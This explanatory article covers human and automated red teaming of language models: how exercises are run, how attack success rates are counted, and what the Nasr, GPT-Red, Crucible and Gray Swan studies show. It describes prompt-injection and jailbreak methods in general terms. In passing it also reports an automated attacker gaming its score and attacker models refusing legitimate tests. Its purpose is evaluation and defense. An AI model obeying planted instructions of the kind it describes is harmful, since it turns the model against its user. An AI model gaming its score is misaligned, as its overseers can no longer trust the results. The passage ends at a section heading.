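# Human Participants in AI Red Teaming: What They Add and Where They Fall Short

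## What people do in an AI red-teaming exercise

AI red teaming is adversarial testing in which people, programs or both try to make an AI system fail so that someone can fix its faults. They have permission from whoever owns the system or runs the test. The system is called the target, and a person who attacks it is a red-teamer. Much of this work is on chatbots and other systems built on large language models, which accept almost any text as input and can fail in more ways than their developers can list in advance.

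*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to military scenario testing, which the US government made a formal practice during the Cold War. Computer security adopted it later. Some AI red-teamers still look for security holes. Others try to get a chatbot to give racist answers, which calls for a different kind of person.

### One exercise from start to finish

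Suppose an online shop has built a shopping assistant. It answers questions about products, looks up a customer's own orders and can issue small discount codes. The shop wants to test it before launch.

The shop's staff first choose four risks to test: the assistant might grant an unauthorized discount, disclose another customer's address, recommend a child's car seat that the maker has recalled, or obey an instruction that a stranger has planted in a product review. Each risk supplies the attack goal for a scenario, which is a fixed combination of that goal, a target (here, the assistant) and a particular task. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar start at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Internal teams set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then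 narrow or widen them. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a method in which a language model brainstorms more attack goals, though the shop would still have to decide which ones matter to it.

The organisers also choose which version of the assistant the red-teamers will test. An early version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but some of its faults may be gone by launch. Testing the finished product shows how the version customers will use behaves, but the first customers may encounter faults before they are fixed.

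Next, somebody writes instructions explaining what the assistant is for, what is off limits, what counts as a failure and how to report one. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some left out what would count as harmful. People also write the starting instructions for automated attacks, and in the paper's simulations, properties of those instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded.

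The red-teamer then attacks the assistant by typing something, reading the reply and trying again. If she talks it into a discount that its rules forbid, she has found a jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to produce forbidden output. The planted review is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the model reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, may here be an innocent customer who asked for a summary of the reviews. The car seat failure is neither, because a polite customer could trigger it with an ordinary question. A program can take over much of this stage, at least where somebody can state the goal precisely.

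A judge, who may be a person or a model, decides whether an output counts as a failure. A reported failure that the judge confirms is called a finding. Software already does much of this judging. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers, of which 39 used a ready-made classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), 35 used a language model as judge and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Human judges are also limited by what they know. Wan and colleagues observe that an annotator who programs can tell whether a piece of code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

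Participants then report what they found. OpenAI asks its red-teamers for the conversation, the category of the problem, a severity rating and notes on how they arrived at the rating. Software can log and sort all this, but the notes on why a reply is dangerous have to come from someone who understands the danger.

Last, someone with authority over the budget and the launch date has to decide what to fix. This can take judgment, because the existing rules may not cover what the red-teamers found. During tests of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI treated this as a fault, built safeguards against it and wrote automated tests to detect it. The shop may face smaller questions of the same kind, such as whether a 15% discount for a persistent customer is a failure or just salesmanship.

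Developers can use red-teamers' findings to build automated tests after the exercise ends. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI took prompts red-teamers had written for the image generator DALL-E 3, used GPT-4 to produce many more like them, and used a classifier to check how the system handled the enlarged set. Programs could then check every later version for the problems people had found.

### The kinds of participant

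In-house specialists know the system and can work on versions that the company doesn't want outsiders to see. Their employer also has an interest in the result. Some professional red-teamers instead work for outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems. In interviews published in *Organization Matters* (2025), people at such firms described their work as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while another interviewee compared red teams to security guards.

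Outside domain experts know the setting where people will use the target, through their profession, language, culture or personal experience. A developer might recruit doctors, lawyers or people who know a region's politics. For OpenAI's o1 models, scientists examined how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Outsiders also reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a developer tests its own model, but they don't remove it, since many have research or business interests of their own and gain early access to an unreleased model.

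Contest entrants compete for prizes or points, and ordinary users may need no qualification. The two groups overlap. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot exercise held in autumn 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was run as a security contest, but any US resident could take part, and participants tried to get as many rule-breaking outputs as they could from three language models. In a later challenge in Singapore, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages, and their qualification was their native language.

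The best-known early study of AI red teaming is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited 324 red-teamers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where crowdworkers do small online jobs for a fee. Each red-teamer held conversations with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

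The crowd produced 38,961 attacks and rated roughly 35% of them successful. About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, so the number of participants somewhat overstates how widely the work was spread. Some of them reused a template many times, as one would expect of people paid by the set. Agreement about which attacks succeeded was also poor. When three more reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale, their agreement with each other and the original red-teamers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

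The crowdworkers' dataset was large, but it still missed some kinds of attack. Anthropic staff, testing informally, had found a successful class of attack that did not appear in it. The researchers also saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the models' training had included code. They could not tell whether the crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge if an answer about drugs or explosives was dangerous or only sounded dangerous.

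Red teamers read a lot of unpleasant material. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly reported enjoying the task, but Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that repeated exposure has harmed content moderators, whose work is similar.

### How an automated attacker works

An automated attacker is a program, usually a language model, that writes attacks, observes the results and revises the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write test cases, which previous studies had left to human annotators. In this DeepMind study, one model wrote questions, the target (a large chatbot) answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. Without special training, the attacker wrote half a million questions. Of these, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 successful attacks, far more than people would probably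 write by hand.

Current automated attackers often also use the replies they receive to improve their next attempts. To get the forbidden discount, a program might send the shopping assistant twenty different messages. A scoring rule then rates each reply, perhaps 0 for a flat refusal, 1 for a working discount code and something in between for a reply that wavers. The program revises the messages with the best scores and sends the new versions, repeating the process until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Some designs also use the scores to retrain the attacking model, so that its next messages are better from the start.

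Before it starts, the program needs a goal to guide the messages it proposes and a scoring rule to determine which ones it keeps. The rule also limits what the program can find. If the rule checks only for discount codes, a reply that discloses a stranger's address scores 0 and the program discards it. A human red-teamer who saw that reply would very likely stop and write it down.

An automated attacker can also score well by repeating one kind of attack. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker with a reward for offensive replies, its success rate in the most aggressive setting rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Partly for this reason, OpenAI later added a second reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing, and the two did seem to test for different weaknesses. In a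 comparison set written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the questions from the automated methods.

### Three ways to count the same results

People usually summarize an exercise by its attack success rate, the number of successes divided by a stated unit, but they divide by different units. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) divides by all the inputs sent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that published rates commonly give the share of attack goals achieved, which can be a very different number.

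In this invented example, five red-teamers test the shopping assistant. Each makes five attempts at each of the four scenarios, for 100 attempts in all. The results below show how many succeeded.

| Red-teamer | Forbidden discount | Another customer's address | Recalled car seat | Planted review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
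| Elif | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 100 attempts succeeded, or 8%. Participants broke three of the four scenarios, or 75%, and two of the five participants succeeded at least once, or 40%. All three figures are correct, but a shop that wants to know whether a determined group of strangers would find a way in should look at the 75%, while one that is about to hire a single tester should look at the 40%.

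The 75% is a pooled success rate, which counts a scenario as broken if any member of the group breaks it. Adding people or attempts can raise this rate but never lower it. On average, each red-teamer broke 15% of the scenarios alone, so comparing the group's pooled result with one run of a program would favor the people. Giving the program thousands of tries and each person five would favor the program.

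Repeating an attack greatly increases the chance that it succeeds at least once. If it works with probability *p* on each independent try, that chance over *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They chose 392 because an earlier study had reported 89% success for its own method, using the best of 392 responses to each request, and 31% for a rival method, using a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat. The success rate was 83% when they counted a request as successful if any of 50 replies succeeded. The study that the requests came from had reported 31% with one reply per request, though it used a different judge.

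The judge's errors also shift the rate. The expected reported rate is the true failure rate times the share of failures the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless replies times the share it wrongly flags. If the shop's true rate is 8% per attempt, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of harmless replies, the reported rate is 0.90 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.92, or nearly 12%, and about four in ten flagged replies are false alarms. Even a fairly careful judge can distort the rate this much when attacks seldom succeed.

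Real judges disagree by similar margins. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges identical replies from two models under the same attack, and the judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model more vulnerable, 4.4% to 1.9%, while another found the reverse, 3.5% to 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference between the models, 4.2% to 5.0%, but she was one person applying one written standard, and the researchers do not treat her labels as the truth either.

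## Tests of human and automated attackers on the same targets

Two published tests have each compared human and automated attackers on the same AI systems, with opposite results. People broke more of the targets in October 2025, but a program broke far more than people did in July 2026. Automated attackers improved a great deal between the tests, but the tests also counted success differently, and it is unknown how much of the change this explains.

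### A contest and a search program

The 2025 test was part of a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or with generic attack software not tailored to the defense. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups, adapted their attacks to each defense and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

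The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The targets were agents, which are language models that can act for a user by calling tools such as email or a calendar. The contest ran them in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated workplaces for testing agents. In each challenge, a user had given the agent a harmless job. The entrant wrote text that the agent would read during the job, trying to make the agent do something else, such as email a stranger. Entrants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls and whether the attack had worked, and they could try again. The organizers hid the names of the models and didn't say whether a defense was in place.

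The automated attacker also worked by trial and revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate passages at a time, guided by another model's scores, from 1 to 10, for earlier attempts. The attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both exercises. At least one entrant broke each scenario, so the entrants scored 100% as a group, compared with 69% for the search program. Only three entrants tried all 29. The best of them scored 75%, and the other two scored lower than the program.

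The program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios, or 20, and the best individual in 75%, or about 22. That gap of roughly two scenarios is so small that a second run might have closed it. The pooled entrants beat the program by nine. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers cannot yet rely on automated methods alone to expose every weakness. The pooled result supports them, but it does not show that one person hired at random, or even one good tester, would find more than the program.

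The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is rough. Entrants ranged from beginners to experts, and some may have used scripts to submit attempts, so the average entrant would be a poor benchmark. People needed fewer queries than the program, but the program can send hundreds of queries while a person is still thinking, so a comparison by time might have favored the program. Entrants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Usually fewer than 500 people tried any one scenario, but that is still many separate attempts to compare with a single run of the program. The researchers would have trusted the result more if every entrant had made the same number of attempts on all 29 scenarios.

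The checking was fairly careful. AgentDojo automatically scores each attack as a success or failure, and human judges ruled on appeals from entrants who thought a score was wrong. The researchers also say they verified all attacks by hand. This was worth doing because, in another of their experiments, an automated attacker learned to raise its score in a way that gave no information about the defense.

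The contest rules were harder on people in some respects. To earn points, an entrant had to get the attacker's task done and leave the agent able to finish the user's job, while the program only had to do the first. The researchers dropped the extra condition when they reported their main results, but entrants had competed under it. Points also fell with every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attack, so entrants were trying to keep their attacks short as well. However, entrants had the advantage of being able to appeal, which nobody did for the program.

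### What pooling does to a score

If 100 people independently test one scenario and each has a 5% chance of breaking it, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.4%. A group of several hundred people can therefore score 100% even if most of them are quite bad at breaking scenarios.

Pooling attempts also helps automated attackers. If a search breaks a scenario 69% of the time, the probability that at least one of three independent runs breaks it is 1 − 0.31³, or 97%. That would be about 28 of the 29 scenarios, so two more runs of the program might have cut the pooled entrants' lead from nine scenarios to one.

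They might also have done much less, because 97% assumes that every scenario is equally difficult. The 69% is an average over scenarios, and very different mixtures of easy and hard ones can produce it:

| Chance that one run breaks a scenario | Average after one run | Average after three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 69% for every scenario | 69% | 97% |
| 95% for half of them, 43% for the other half | 69% | 91% |
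| 100% for 69% of them, 0% for the rest | 69% | 69% |

Extra runs add little on a scenario that the first run would almost certainly break, and nothing on one that the program cannot break. Because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* is concave in *p*, any spread in difficulty lowers the pooled result for a given average *p*. The 97% is therefore the most that three runs could be expected to reach. The same goes for people. If the 100 testers each have a 9.9% chance on half the scenarios and a 0.1% chance on the other half, their average is still 5%, but together they break only about 55% of the scenarios.

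Difficulty varied widely between targets. On a larger set of AgentDojo tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with a defense called Spotlighting. People also found some targets much harder than others. On one task with Spotlighting in place, 43.7% of their submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.4% against a version of GPT-5 Mini.

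Attempts may also fail together for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Contest entrants read the same forums and know the same tricks. Every run of the search uses the same model to generate attack ideas, so a kind of attack that the model never generates will probably be missing from all of them. Still, the researchers observed large differences between runs and expected several fresh starts to help considerably. A longer run would probably help less, since most runs stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

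### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced an automated attacker of the same name on 15 July, reported the opposite result. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against its own model GPT-5.1 on an internal replica of a prompt injection contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and human attackers succeeded in 13%.

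*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker model through self-play, in which the attacker and a defender model both learn by competing with each other. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and one place where it may insert text, such as a search result or a file. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the responses before it submits a final attack. Software checks whether the attack obeys the limits of the scenario, and the attacker gets a reward only if the attack is valid and works. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's job. Training adjusts both models based on the result, so each tends to face a stronger opponent in later rounds.

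In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, which pushed it to look for each one's weaknesses. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 product. The 2025 search, by comparison, used a commercial model that had not been specially trained to attack.

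OpenAI also tested GPT-Red outside a simulation, on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practicing on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reports no human attempt at these three goals, so the test is evidence that GPT-Red is useful but not that it is better than a person.

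The announcement and the paper omit much of what a reader needs to interpret 84% against 13%. Neither gives the number of scenarios, the number of attempts on each side, or how OpenAI combined different people's results. They also describe the measure differently, the announcement as a share of scenarios and the paper as an average attack success rate. In most scenarios of the original contest, the agent's final reply had to conceal the attack, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its replica kept this rule.

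OpenAI says that human and third-party red-teaming will continue alongside GPT-Red, but it has published no formal division of labor. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks aimed at content the model's rules forbid. OpenAI presumably has the most reason to keep people working on these. One way the company combines the two is to give GPT-Red an attack that a person devised and have it generate variations.

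People and programs can also find the same kind of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a novel class of attack, and the same class had the highest success rate of any strategy that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the contest entries. It isn't clear whether GPT-Red or the contestants found it first.

### Why the result changed

The table sets out how the two tests differed.

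| | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Several models from 2025, with various defenses | GPT-5.1 |
| Shared scenarios | 29 | Not disclosed |
| Automated attacker | Search using an ordinary commercial model | Model trained to attack |
| Program's budget | One run of up to 800 queries per scenario | Not disclosed |
| Program's score | 69% | 84% |
| People's score | 100% pooled, 75% for the best individual | 13%, method of combining not disclosed |

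The simplest explanation for the change is that the attacking programs got better, and the best evidence comes from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI also tried GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, on the same scenarios and target. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it out, it did about as well as people. When it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 first, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate exercise with ten data theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the hard ones. Testing drafts and training each seem to help, and the 2025 search relied only on testing drafts. That search was still a large advance on older methods. One well-known older method uses 256,000 queries, in 500 steps of 512, to produce a 20-token suffix.

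Some automated attackers also do badly because they refuse to attack. In a May 2026 study of AI agents, the security company Dreadnode found that some attacker models refuse to compose legitimate tests. If experimenters record each refusal as a failed attack, they may underestimate the model's skill. Large developers can get around this. For some of their other experiments, Nasr and colleagues used an attacker with no safety training, and Wallace and colleagues used an internal model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. A small company that rents a commercial model may not have that option, so copying a developer's method may not be enough to match its published success rate.

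Better attack programs cannot explain why people's scores fell from 100% to 13%, but harder targets might. The target, GPT-5.1, was one of the more robust models in the original contest. But GPT-Red scored 84% against the same target, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap between GPT-Red and the human attackers.

The choice of target may have favored GPT-Red. It began as a later model from the same family as GPT-5.1 and trained against a range of OpenAI's models, including some more robust than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 itself seems not to have been one of those targets, but when Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from the training run on other versions of GPT, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. For the contest's entrants, GPT-5.1 was one of 13 models from nine developers, and its name was disguised. OpenAI reports no comparison between GPT-Red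 and people on another company's model, where GPT-Red would lose any advantage it gets from being related to its target.

The remaining question is how OpenAI counted successes, because the 13% for people looks odd next to the original contest's results. Dziemian and colleagues report that entrants together broke 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, on Claude Opus 4.5. This was the lowest share for any model in the comparison, which included GPT-5.1. If OpenAI had used the contest's scenarios and results, and had counted a scenario as broken when any entrant broke it, people would have scored at least 35%.

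The contest's success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, so 13% is too high to be an average over attempts. It is also too low to be a pooled score.

OpenAI may have replayed a selection of the contest's attacks on GPT-5.1 and averaged the results. Wallace and colleagues say that they took the contest's dataset, removed the human-written attack from each environment, and had the models write a new one. One dataset of this kind contains 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, but only 109 of them came from attacks on GPT-5.1. If this was the human side of the comparison, the 13% mostly measures how well attacks written for other models work on GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-Red could write its attacks for GPT-5.1 and rehearse them. That would fit the finding that GPT-5.5 matched people with one unrehearsed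 attack. This explanation is still a guess, and there is evidence against it, since the announcement describes the human attacks as proposed against GPT-5.1.

On a pooled count, people's score against GPT-5.1 could be anywhere from 35% to 100%, so GPT-Red could lead by 49 percentage points or not at all. The count would also put people at a slight disadvantage, because the organizers added GPT-5.1 partway through the contest and it received fewer attempts than the other models.

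The human advantage in 2025 nearly disappears when the results are counted by individual. One entrant was slightly ahead of the search and two were behind it, so there was little individual lead for GPT-Red to overturn. The evidence that programs have improved is strong, but the claim that they went from well behind people to far ahead of them in nine months depends on comparing a pooled human score with one that is probably not pooled.

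### What a fair comparison would need

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 paper by Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, found that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that had held automated attacks to single-digit rates. The result is hard to interpret because the people could talk to the model over several turns, while the automated attacks had to work in one message. The gap might reflect human ingenuity, or models might be easier to break over several turns, whether the attacker is a person or a program. Separating the two explanations would take four groups, with people and programs each attacking both in one message and over several turns. The developers of the defenses still learned that their single-message tests had missed a serious weakness.

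Suppose the online shop is deciding whether to pay red-teamers or rent an automated attacker to test its shopping assistant. It would first fix the scenarios, then give both sides the same version of the assistant, the same number of turns and the same places to insert text. Both should also get the same feedback. During training, GPT-Red often had access to the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which a person typing into a chat window normally can't see. The same rules for success should apply to both sides, with no extra condition or reward for brevity for only one of them.

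Human and automated attackers also need to attack the current version of the assistant. OpenAI reran the old contest attacks on GPT-5.6, a model it had trained with GPT-Red's help, and all of them failed; the one apparent success was a grading error. Those attacks were written for older models, and people who adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6 might do better, so replaying old attacks is a poor measure of what human red-teamers can do to a new system.

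Effort is harder to equalize because no unit suits both sides. The program would be idle for most of the day if both sides had the same number of queries, and it could make thousands of attempts for each one a person makes if they had the same hours. The shop could instead plot each side's success against queries, working time and money, and compare the two at its own budget. Neither the 2025 test nor OpenAI's gives a cost per broken scenario, which is probably the figure a buyer would most want.

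The success rate per attempt would not be a good substitute. In the 2025 contest, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash on one task, and 43.7% succeeded against the same model with the Spotlighting defense. The defense probably did not make the model so much easier to attack. Entrants who had already broken a challenge had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of the same attack, and each success would have raised the rate.

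The shop also has to compare equal numbers of people and program runs. If *n* people try a scenario and *s* succeed, the chance that a random group of *k* of them includes at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For example, if 20 people try the forbidden discount and 3 succeed, a random group of five has a 60% chance of including a success. The shop can calculate this chance for each scenario, average the results and compare the average with five separate runs of the program. Calculating each scenario separately avoids assuming that they are all equally difficult.

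A fair comparison of human and automated attackers requires every attacker to try every scenario with the same limit on attempts. In an open contest, people tend to choose the challenges they think they can win. Only three of the roughly 500 entrants in the 2025 contest tried all 29 shared scenarios. A paid group would be smaller but easier to keep to a plan. The organization running the test should also record each person's experience, because an average over experts and beginners may not describe anyone it could hire.

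The judge should not know whether a person or a program wrote an attack. The judge should also check a sample of reported failures from both human and automated attackers, because checking only the reported successes would catch false alarms but miss successful attacks that the software wrongly marked as failures. Refusals by the attacking model should be recorded separately, because switching to a different model might fix them.

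All of this measures success at goals set in advance, as the 2025 test and OpenAI's did. The shop could add a session without set goals, in which each side reports anything that looks wrong and the judge counts the confirmed findings not on the original list.

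## What contest and platform records show about human attackers

Public contests and practice platforms rarely allow a fair comparison, because people choose what to attack, how to attack it and when to give up. But they leave large records; one platform and two contests together logged more than two million attempts on AI systems.

Contest and platform records show how much people differ in skill, how long they keep trying, how quickly they succeed and how often they reuse an attack that worked. They don't show how the same person would have done with another method. Suppose users who write attack programs solve 70% of the challenges they try, and users who type attacks by hand solve 48%. Someone who switched from typing to writing programs might solve 70%, or might still solve 48% because the programmers were better attackers to begin with. Only an experiment that assigned methods at random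 could separate these explanations.

### Typing and automation on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 400 days of logs from Crucible, a free practice platform run by the security company Dreadnode. In a typical challenge, the user tries to extract a secret hidden in a model's instructions or in a database the model can reach. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

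Success here is measured per pair of one user and one challenge, and a pair counts as a success if the user ever solves the challenge. Only 2.0% of individual attempts succeeded. Of about 6,600 pairs, 347 (5.2%) involved automation. Mulla and colleagues describe the 5.2% as a share of users, but it matches the share of pairs.

The logs did not record whether a user was running a program, so the researchers had to infer it. They divided each user's attempts into sessions, starting a new one after five minutes without a request. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. For the rest, they trained a classifier to look for signs such as evenly spaced requests, then had two language models review the sessions most likely to be automated. A session counted as automated if either model flagged it, and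 one automated session made the whole pair automated. The two models often disagreed, with Claude 3.7 flagging 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagging 881. The researchers acknowledge that they probably mistook some people for programs.

These rules partly sort users by persistence. Someone who stops after three messages is classed as manual, and the median user made only 18 attempts in all. Someone who keeps trying for days has many more chances to be classed as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the gap of 22 percentage points may largely reflect how long people kept trying. Automation has a real advantage in that it makes it much easier to keep trying, but a paid tester who has to work a full day either way might lose less by working manually than these users did.

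Mulla and colleagues also warn that people tend to automate when a challenge is hard, which could distort the overall averages. Their figures for each challenge suggest that this had little effect. If manual users had faced the same mix of challenges as users who automated, and had kept their success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. People used some automation on two challenges that no manual user solved, but they also used a lot on easy ones. The remaining explanations for the gap are the people, their persistence and the programs themselves, and the logs don't show how much each contributed.

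The researchers recommend a mixed approach, in which a person finds a promising line of attack and a program tries variations of it. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Users who combined typing with automation solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. The lower rate doesn't show that mixing is a bad idea either, because many users who mixed methods had presumably turned to a program after typing failed. The study also counted their successes as automated, even when they had typed the winning message themselves.

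Among users who succeeded, manual users were faster than automated ones. The paper reports that they were 5.2 times faster, but its medians, 1.5 minutes for manual users and 11.6 for automated users, imply a ratio of nearly eight. This difference is mostly what one would expect if people chose their methods sensibly, because a challenge that takes two minutes by hand is rarely worth automating. Solving time also covered everything from the first attempt to the successful one, including breaks and time spent writing code. The results varied between challenges, and for several of them only one or two automated users succeeded, which is too few to compare speeds.

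Dreadnode sells AI security testing and has a commercial interest in showing that automation works, though its researchers disclose most of these weaknesses themselves. Most of the targets ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, Mixtral or Llama models, which are now very old. The differences between users are probably still more relevant than the success rates. Of the 1,674 users, 41.1% never solved anything, and one user made 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the total.

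### Two contests with prizes

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, hosted the two contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Entrants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, trying to make agents break their own rules either by talking to them directly or by prompt injection. The other was Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection contest, which ran for three weeks and had a $40,000 prize pool. OpenAI later replicated its scenarios to test GPT-Red.

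| | Crucible | Agent contest, 2025 | Prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,674 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 214,271 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 4,214 | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 2.0% | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| The same results in another unit | 48.8% of user and challenge pairs | 12.7% of user sessions | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging |

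Attacks succeeded at about the same rate per attempt in both contests, so the drop in the published rate from 12.7% in the first to 3.2% in the second does not show that agents became much safer. The per-attempt rates are also weak evidence of whether the models improved, because the second contest usually required the agent's final reply to conceal the attack, and the first did not.

In the agent contest, prompt injection worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct conversation in 5.7%. Together, the almost 2,000 entrants broke every model in every scenario at least once, which is unsurprising given their number.

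A few people made most of the attacks. In the prompt injection contest, the top 50 of 464 entrants made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. Attacks were similarly concentrated among Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers.

Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a small number of skilled participants had a large influence on the results, but it might equally reflect effort. If the 50 people who made the most attempts were largely the same as the 50 who had the most successes, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's, and they had more successes because they made 60 times as many attempts. However, the best entrants may have spent their time on the hardest models, which would make them look less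 skilled than they were. To tell skill from effort, anyone hiring red-teamers from a leaderboard would have to compare people on the same targets.

### Copying, and attacks that work on several models

Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the prompt injection contest, so entrants do not seem to have been running out of attacks that worked. Reused attacks probably explain part of this steady rise. For several models, successes began to come faster partway through, and the researchers think entrants had found a broadly effective attack and were repeating it.

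The researchers searched the successful attacks for families of near-identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. One person wrote all 63 successes in the largest family, which covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The next three families also came from one person each, while nine people contributed to the fifth. The clearest copying was therefore people reusing their own attacks. Those 63 successes may represent a single discovery, and a developer who counted them as 63 separate weaknesses would badly overestimate the number of faults to fix.

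To see whether attacks worked beyond the model they were written for, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful ones against all 13 models in the contest and two others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The 276 that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in the earlier contest, and also found that attacks transferred well between models from the same developer.

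Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat a robust model exploits a more basic weakness that many models share. But entrants could also try an attack on an easy model first and refine it for harder ones, so an attack that beat Claude Opus 4.5 may already have beaten several of the models it was later replayed on. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates. The replays were also noisy. Each attack ran once per model, and many failed even against the model they had originally beaten.

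Under either explanation, attacks that beat the strongest available model are a good first test for a new one, and a system that withstands attacks written for weak models may still be easy to break.

### DEF CON and the queue for the judges

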